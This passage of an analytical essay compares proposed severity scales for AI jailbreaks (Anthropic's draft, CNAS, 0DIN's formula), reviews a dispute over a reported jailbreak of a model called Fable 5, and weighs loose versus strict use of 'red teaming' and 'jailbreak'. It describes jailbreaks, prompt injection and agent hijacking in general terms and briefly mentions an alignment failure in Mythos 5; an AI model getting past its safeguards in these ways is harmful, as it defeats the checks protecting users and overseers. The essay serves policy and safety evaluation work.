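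*BV* is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, and *BM* is the share of tested models. *RT*, for "retargetability", is the share of forbidden subjects on which it works. *FD*, for "fidelity", is the average quality of the replies. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces replies with an average quality of 80%. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95.

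The formula has no term for what an attacker could already do without the jailbreak. Suppose a second jailbreak works on only one of the ten models, the most capable in the world, but gives perfect answers on every subject. It would score 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3), or 6.65, slightly less than 0DIN's example. That may be the right order for a company that wants to know which techniques threaten the most products, but a government worried about one exceptionally capable model would probably reverse it.

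The two ratings can move in opposite directions because the CJS scale measures the extra risk from a particular jailbreak, while 0DIN measures the reach of a technique. The CJS level tends to fall if a dozen other models give the same dangerous help, since jailbreaking one more adds little capability. The 0DIN score rises if one technique breaks the safeguards of a dozen models. 0DIN does make one allowance for weak safeguards by rejecting techniques that work only on models from xAI, Mistral or Cohere, which it considers too prone to break their own rules.

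0DIN's five standard tests cover illegal drugs, chemical and biological weapons, and copying a novel. None covers hacking, so they would not have scored the Amazon technique.

CNAS published a third proposal four days before Anthropic's. Under it, the government would judge a jailbreak's severity by universality, depth, "unlocks" (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak). Depth refers to whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent.

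| What the assessor considers | CJS draft | CNAS proposal | 0DIN score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Part of unlocks | Not counted |
| Range of tasks or subjects | Breadth | Universality | Retargetability |
| Number of models and companies affected | Not counted | Not a separate criterion | 40% of the score |
| Quality of the replies | Part of capability gain | Not a separate criterion | Fidelity |
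| Effort needed for an attack | Ease of weaponization | Not a separate criterion | Not counted |
| How easily others can get the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion | Not counted |
| Success in long conversations and agent tasks | Not counted | Depth | Not counted |

### Objections to the draft scale

Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, calls Anthropic's criteria a solid foundation but objects that they leave out where the model is used. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot and a serious danger in an agent that can change a company's live systems. The newsletter compares this omission with the history of CVSS. For years, US government agencies set repair deadlines for software flaws mainly by CVSS scores, which do not show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The agencies have since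 moved to a method that gives such factors more weight.

This is a good reason not to base a response on a CJS level alone, but a weaker objection to the scale itself. Anthropic cannot know how every customer will use its model, so it can only publish a general severity rating and leave customers to consider their own systems. The newsletter's concern is that most organisations will skip that step, as they did with CVSS.

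Because of the baseline, a jailbreak's severity rating also falls as soon as a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even if the first developer has fixed nothing. This correctly reflects the additional risk, but it could weaken the case for good safeguards at every company, because each could point to the least protected competitor. The scale needs a companion measure of how well a model's safeguards work, regardless of what other companies allow.

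Because the score takes discoverability into account, a jailbreak scores lower if the researcher who reports it keeps the technique confidential than if they publish it. This reflects the immediate danger fairly well. But if a developer also used the score to decide how quickly to act, researchers who responsibly kept a technique confidential could wait longer for a fix.

Adding the scores for the four criteria also hides useful information. A powerful technique known to one trusted researcher could receive the same total as a modest technique shared by thousands of people. The first needs secrecy and a thorough fix, while the second may need a quick block and a public warning. Developers should therefore publish the four scores along with the level.

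The companies that draft the scale would also apply it to their own products. Anthropic has been working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber would prefer that an independent body maintain it, such as OWASP, which is already developing a broader score for weaknesses in AI systems. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that OWASP project and acknowledges the bias. Still, there is reason to take the concern about companies rating their own products seriously, because in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's experience, developers listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of findings and decide on their own when to update a safeguard.

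In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble criteria in Anthropic's earlier draft. The system was still a proposal, and wider industry support does not by itself answer the objection that developers would be rating their own models.

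### What a shared definition would have settled

Agreeing on a definition of "jailbreak" could have ended the argument over whether the Amazon researchers had jailbroken anything and moved the discussion on to more important questions. If a jailbreak is any deliberate and successful attempt to get past a developer's restriction, they had, and Moussouris could have accepted the word and argued that the restriction was too broad. If a jailbreak has to produce harmful help, officials would have needed to show harm before using the word.

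It would also have helped if everyone had named the same target. "Someone has jailbroken Mythos" suggests that an outsider can now freely use a powerful hacking tool. "Someone got Fable 5 to do a task it normally refuses" is much less alarming and, on the published evidence, more accurate. With a shared severity scale, officials and Anthropic might have had to state their assumptions about how much capability the jailbreak added, which a third party such as CAISI could then have checked.

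Finding out what the technique would reveal in unfamiliar software required testing, which no definition could replace. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and run it against other models before the government decides how to respond. In June this might have taken longer than the administration was willing to wait, but even a quick comparison with GPT-5.5 would have addressed Anthropic's main defense.

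The remaining disagreements were about acceptable risk. Moussouris accepted that a model that repairs code might help attackers, but thought it would help defenders more. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, and thought that could take a few weeks. Neither a better classifier nor a finding of CJS-0 could have met that demand, because the official was worried about a new level of hacking ability, not only about one way of reaching it.

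The order in which the models returned supports the same conclusion. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet the government released it first, to approved organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the Commerce Department had assessed "diversion risks", an export-control term for the danger that a product will reach the wrong people. Officials were thus willing to let trusted users have a model with weaker restrictions from the start, although they had been unwilling to accept a reported gap in Fable 5's much stronger restrictions when the general public had access.

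People also disagreed about who should make such decisions. Earlier in June the administration had issued an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models. David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, had made sure the order did not create a licensing system. After the export controls, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the country now had a licensing system in practice. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. A common severity scale would be useful in such a process, although lawmakers or regulators would still have to choose the level at which a company must withdraw its model.

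## Arguments for and against stricter use of the terms

In the dispute over Fable 5, officials, Anthropic and Moussouris each meant something different by "jailbreak". Critics of AI vocabulary think such loose usage is itself harmful, a complaint people were making long before chatbots existed.

### An old complaint about names

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that his field had always been "on the border of respectability". According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, he concentrated on three mistakes AI researchers make, including what he called "wishful mnemonics". For example, a programmer who names a piece of code UNDERSTAND may begin to feel that the program understands. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later revived the criticism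 and called for more precise, less flattering terms.

McDermott suggested that programmers replace suggestive names with meaningless symbols and see whether they still admire the system. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, repeats his example of a program that records happiness as a STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the program looks much less clever.

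McDermott's test also works on press releases. If a company announced that experts had spent six months "G1073-ing" its model, readers would ask what the experts had done. They may not ask when the word is "red-teaming", because they think they already know what it means. The comparison is imperfect because McDermott's programmers named their code after something it did not do, whereas AI developers have extended the name of a real practice to cover other practices.

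In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) call a term "overloaded" when researchers loosely use a word that has a precise technical meaning. In mathematics, "deconvolution" means reversing an operation called convolution, but designers of neural networks also use it for a different operation, so readers have to work out which one a paper is describing. Lipton and Steinhardt also warn about "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's name for words that combine several meanings. Two papers about "interpretability" may seem to disagree when they are about different things. "Red teaming" was a fairly precise term in computer security, but AI developers overloaded it until it became a suitcase word.

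Overloading a term can also hide a lack of progress. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that "reading comprehension", once a grand challenge for AI, came to mean accurate predictions on particular datasets. Similarly, a company that runs a fixed list of prompts and calls this red teaming may appear to have done the much harder work of finding out what a determined opponent could do.

### The argument in four premises

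Applied to AI testing, the case against loose usage has four premises:

1. People use one word for activities that prove different things.
2. Readers take the word in its strongest sense.
3. People make decisions based on that reading.
4. Clearer words would change those decisions.

If all four are true, and the changed decisions would be better ones, then loose usage does harm that stricter usage could prevent.

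Organisations have used "red teaming" for both capability elicitation and adversarial testing, which are used to answer different questions. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, conclude that the term refers to any testing procedure that can uncover harmful capabilities in a supposedly safe model. Chouldechova and colleagues found the usual sense so broad that they used jailbreaking alone for their detailed argument. But a broad term can work well if people specify what they mean. "Medical test" covers both a pregnancy test and a brain scan, and doctors avoid confusion by saying which one they have ordered. Likewise, the breadth of "red teaming" does harm only if details are missing and readers fill them in themselves.

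LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that audiences understand many AI terms in their familiar senses, and that speakers benefit. In what they call "glosslighting", a speaker uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, the audience understands it in the familiar sense, and the speaker can retreat to the technical sense if anyone objects. In one of their examples, Wei and colleagues leave open whether a language model is really reasoning, but write in their paper's title that a prompting method "elicits reasoning". Glosslighting does not require an intention to deceive, since it can also result from foreseeable misunderstandings and from incentives that reward ambiguity.

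A company could mislead customers by describing its AI system as "red-teamed". Customers might imagine independent attackers who were free to try anything. If a journalist then discovered that employees had spent an afternoon typing offensive prompts, the company could reply that the industry uses the term for that too.

However, the evidence about how readers interpret these terms is weak. LaCroix and colleagues analyse research papers, company statements and headlines, which show what people write but not what readers conclude. Many of their examples compare software to a human mind, and people may interpret a term from computer security more cautiously. The US Copyright Office, for example, did not assume that jailbreaking a chatbot was like jailbreaking a phone. Researchers could settle much of this question by telling one group that a model "was red-teamed", giving another group a plain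 description of the same test, and asking both how safe they think the model is.

If readers take the terms in their strongest sense, they will overestimate the safety of a "red-teamed" model and the danger of a "jailbroken" one. Developers would benefit from the first mistake, and researchers seeking attention and companies selling security products would benefit from the second, so none of them can be relied on to correct the usage that suits them.

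There is better evidence that the terms influence decisions. Gillespie and colleagues observe that red-teaming reassures the public, governments and investors, and that OpenAI featured it on the launch page for its video generator Sora. President Biden's 2023 executive order made red-team results part of federal oversight. CSET warned that if regulators require red-teaming without agreeing on what it means, the requirement will be "wide open for interpretation".

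But a decision that mentions red teaming may depend on more than the term. Officials who received test results under Biden's order could have seen what the testers did, and the officials who restricted Fable 5 had Amazon's report as well as the word "jailbreak". Customers and members of the public are more likely to rely on the term alone, because they often see only an announcement.

The weakest premise in the case for stricter use is that clearer words would change decisions. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a paper on image recognition that carefully limited its claim of human-level performance to a particular task, but popular articles continued to describe such programs as "surpassing human abilities". They conclude that a single careful paper was not enough to correct the public discussion. A better definition of "jailbreak" would not have settled the whole Fable 5 dispute either, because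 the dispute was partly about acceptable risk.

The best evidence that stricter definitions change behavior comes from the 2024 contest at DEF CON, where a stricter definition of a flaw helped at least one participant move from single jailbreaks to general failures. But the judges also rejected weak reports and paid for good ones, so the definition was probably not the only cause.

The premise is more plausible if "clearer words" includes giving more information. A manager who reads "capability test, safeguards off" at the top of a report is less likely to take a high score as proof that the safeguards failed. This helps mainly because the manager learns that the safeguards were off, and a report titled "red-team evaluation" could include that fact too.

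### The case for loose words

Words shift their meaning in every field, usually without much harm. Gillespie and colleagues repeat Micah Zenko's account of the "Devil's Advocate", whom the Catholic Church appointed in the thirteenth century to question candidates for sainthood. People now use the phrase for anyone who argues the other side, and this doesn't cause confusion. Lipton and Steinhardt themselves accept that suitcase words can be useful outside technical arguments. For example, "artificial intelligence" may be a good name for a university department even if its members disagree about what intelligence is.

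A broad term can also help people work together. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes how this happened at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, founded in 1908. Its first director, the zoologist Joseph Grinnell, wanted to study how the environment affects the evolution and distribution of species. He depended on other people, most of whom didn't need his theories. Amateur collectors wanted to preserve California's wildlife, trappers wanted money, and university administrators had to serve the people of the state.

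Star and Griesemer argue that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation" and that "boundary objects" made this cooperation possible. A boundary object is "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". It has a loose structure when several groups share it and a more definite one when a single group uses it. California was a boundary object for the museum. The amateurs' maps showed campsites and trails, while the biologists' maps divided the state into ecological zones, but both had the same outline. Each group could therefore do its own work and still contribute to a common project.

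The term "red teaming" is flexible enough for different professions to use in their own ways. An engineer can understand it as a search for software flaws, a lawyer as evidence of reasonable care, and a social scientist as a study of who might suffer harm. Microsoft's mixed team of specialists could hardly have waited for an agreed theory before starting work, and neither could the practitioners Ren and colleagues interviewed, who described the job in quite different ways.

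It is less clear that red teaming keeps a common identity. Everyone at the museum could recognise the border of California, but nothing comparable separates red teaming from other tests. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which supports public red teaming, acknowledges that the practice has no coherent theoretical foundation. It suggests that the main aim is "coverage", a comprehensive view of the ways a system could do harm. But a security red team that wants to copy one payroll record needs only one route to it and may ignore every other weakness. If coverage is the common core of AI red teaming, the practice has lost an important feature of the security exercise.

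Even if red teaming is a boundary object, that justifies using the term loosely only among people who work together. Grinnell and his collectors each had their own detailed version, and they could ask one another questions. Someone who reads in an advertisement that a chatbot "has been red-teamed" has neither advantage. An AI company can therefore reasonably use the broad term to organise a team and still owe the public a more specific account of what the team did.

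### Whether AI testing is a security matter

Some security specialists want to keep more of the original meaning. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025) argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of cyber red-teaming. They think AI testers would benefit from imitating realistic adversaries, agreeing on formal rules of engagement and developing tools that make tests repeatable. Security teams, in turn, would have to learn that AI systems often contain bugs nobody can patch, which affects what the teams should disclose and how they should limit the damage.

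Calling something a security matter can also have political effects. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of these effects, securitisation theory, in 1998. In their account, a political actor presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value. If the audience accepts this, the actor can justify extraordinary measures that would be hard to defend in ordinary politics. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) summarises security, in this theory, as a status that people give to an issue, not an objective condition. The theory explains why people treat an issue as an emergency, but cannot settle whether the threat is real or whether they are right to treat it that way.

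The export controls on Fable 5 fit the theory fairly well, since officials called the model a national security threat and restricted it three days after its release. But they might have acted the same way if Amazon had reported an "unexpected answer" instead of a jailbreak, because they were worried about the model's hacking ability.

Spelda and Stritecky use a later version of the theory, associated with Didier Bigo, which focuses on routine work rather than emergencies. They begin with a problem in software testing. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches has 2³⁰ possible paths, or more than a billion, so testers can try only a sample. To predict how the rest will behave, they have to assume something about how errors are distributed. Language models present the same problem, because no sample of replies can guarantee how a model will respond to every future request. Spelda and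 Stritecky argue that companies use routines such as repeated red teaming to cover the gap between what their tests can prove and the safety they promise, and that these routines make the promises seem acceptable.

Red teaming cannot guarantee safety, but people can reasonably put some trust in a product without a guarantee. They trust bank software, for example, although nobody tests every path through it. Calling a routine test a security practice does not show whether it provides substantial evidence of safety or almost none.

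#### The AI Safety Institute's new name

In February 2025, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025). The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would have a new team on criminal misuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

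It is hard to tell how much changed. The government announced that protecting national security and protecting citizens from crime "will become founding principles" of its approach to AI, but Kyle said in a written statement to Parliament that they would "continue to be a driving principle". Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would drop its focus on bias and free speech, but quoted Kyle as saying its work "won't change".

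Leal (2025), in *Security methods, safety goals*, worries that organisations give work labelled "security" to security staff, who measure it by the breaches they prevent and may neglect biased treatment or subtle manipulation. The renaming of the UK's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute seems to support this concern, but ministers chose the new name and the narrower remit together, so the name may not have caused the narrowing. The new name also has not confined the institute to crime and hostile users, since its 2026 investigation of Mythos 5 concerned an alignment failure.

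#### When "attack" is the wrong word

The word "attack" suggests someone is trying to cause the failure. If a recruitment tool gives lower scores to applicants whose names suggest they are immigrants, none of the applicants has attacked it. No single score proves the bias, so testers have to compare many pairs of applications that differ only in the name. A team that thinks in terms of attacks may look for one shocking reply and miss the pattern. Players at the 2023 DEF CON contest attempted the task about inconsistent treatment of two groups far less often than the credit card task. Task difficulty may explain part of the difference, but a contest that rewards quick successes is poorly suited to finding bias.

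Chatbots also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer who had only asked for help, and calling his question an attack would shift the blame from the airline to him. Similarly, a pupil who gets a chatbot to write an essay it was supposed to refuse has broken a rule, but the misuse is minor, and a school that calls it an attack may respond too harshly.

Some users are adversaries, including criminals who use jailbreaks. Testers who ignore them will underestimate the risk, because an adversary looks for the rare input that works and then uses it repeatedly. Leal tested 24 leading or nearly leading models set up as business chatbots with the same guardrails, and found that every one was exploitable, with attack success rates ranging from a few percent to well over 60%. Leal warns that a company that thinks only about "safety" may produce impressive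 documents for a chatbot that the first competent attacker can break.

"Attack" is the right word when somebody searches for an input that makes the system fail. When a failure happens without such a search, "error", "bias" or "misuse" is more accurate. Leal's proposal to use security methods for safety goals is sensible, as long as testers also use other methods for failures that involve no attacker.

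### Comparing the remedies

Replacing the terms would take more work than any other remedy. "Red team" appears in job titles, contracts and an annex to the EU's AI Act, and people would still need to know the old term to understand existing documents. Lipton and Steinhardt observe that once researchers give a suggestive term a technical meaning, later authors confuse readers whether they keep it or replace it. One paper tried to solve this problem for the term "deconvolution" by writing "upconvolution (deconvolution)", which Lipton and Steinhardt call awkward.

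New terms can also lose their precision quickly. Within about a year after Willison coined "prompt injection", some researchers were using it interchangeably with "jailbreak". A new name is most useful when it refers to a specific test. CAISI's "agent hijacking" is more informative than "red teaming", although it largely duplicates "indirect prompt injection".

Fixed definitions would be less disruptive than new words, but people would first have to agree on them. CSET wants a shared definition of red teaming that covers both safety and security. Majumdar and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red teaming, so agreement could take years. A narrow definition might leave out tests for bias, while one as broad as Biden's would let a company do very little and still claim full credit for red teaming.

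Defining a term strictly is worth the effort in a law or contract, where someone has to decide whether a company has done what it promised. The definition needs to apply only to that law or contract, so the rest of the industry does not have to agree on it. For example, a hospital buying a chatbot can define red teaming in its contract as ten days of testing by people who did not build the product.

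The easiest remedy is to keep the familiar words and require testers to describe their tests. Testers already know most of what they would have to report, such as the seven minimum facts behind a claim. Chouldechova and colleagues want anyone who publishes an attack success rate to define the quantity they are estimating, under a threat model that includes probabilities. For example, a company could estimate the chance that a fraudster with no technical training gets usable help within five tries, on a request drawn at random from a stated list. Readers could then understand the result even if they disagreed about whether the exercise was red teaming.

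Grinnell's museum used a similar method. Star and Griesemer attribute the museum's success to standardised procedures as well as to boundary objects. Collectors recorded the habitat and time of capture in a standard notebook, so biologists could use specimens from people who knew nothing about evolutionary theory. The rules specified how to collect an animal but did not require collectors to share a reason for doing so. AI testers could likewise agree on what to record about a test while still disagreeing about its purpose.

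A description does not help people who read only the headline, and companies may leave out details that make a test look weak. Grinnell could insist on good records because collectors who wanted money or scientific recognition had to meet his standards. AI companies need someone with similar power over them. Regulators could reject a safety report that does not state which safeguards were on, and large customers could refuse to buy without that information. Journalists have less power, but they can ask what the testers tried and what result would have counted as a failure before repeating that a model was red-teamed.
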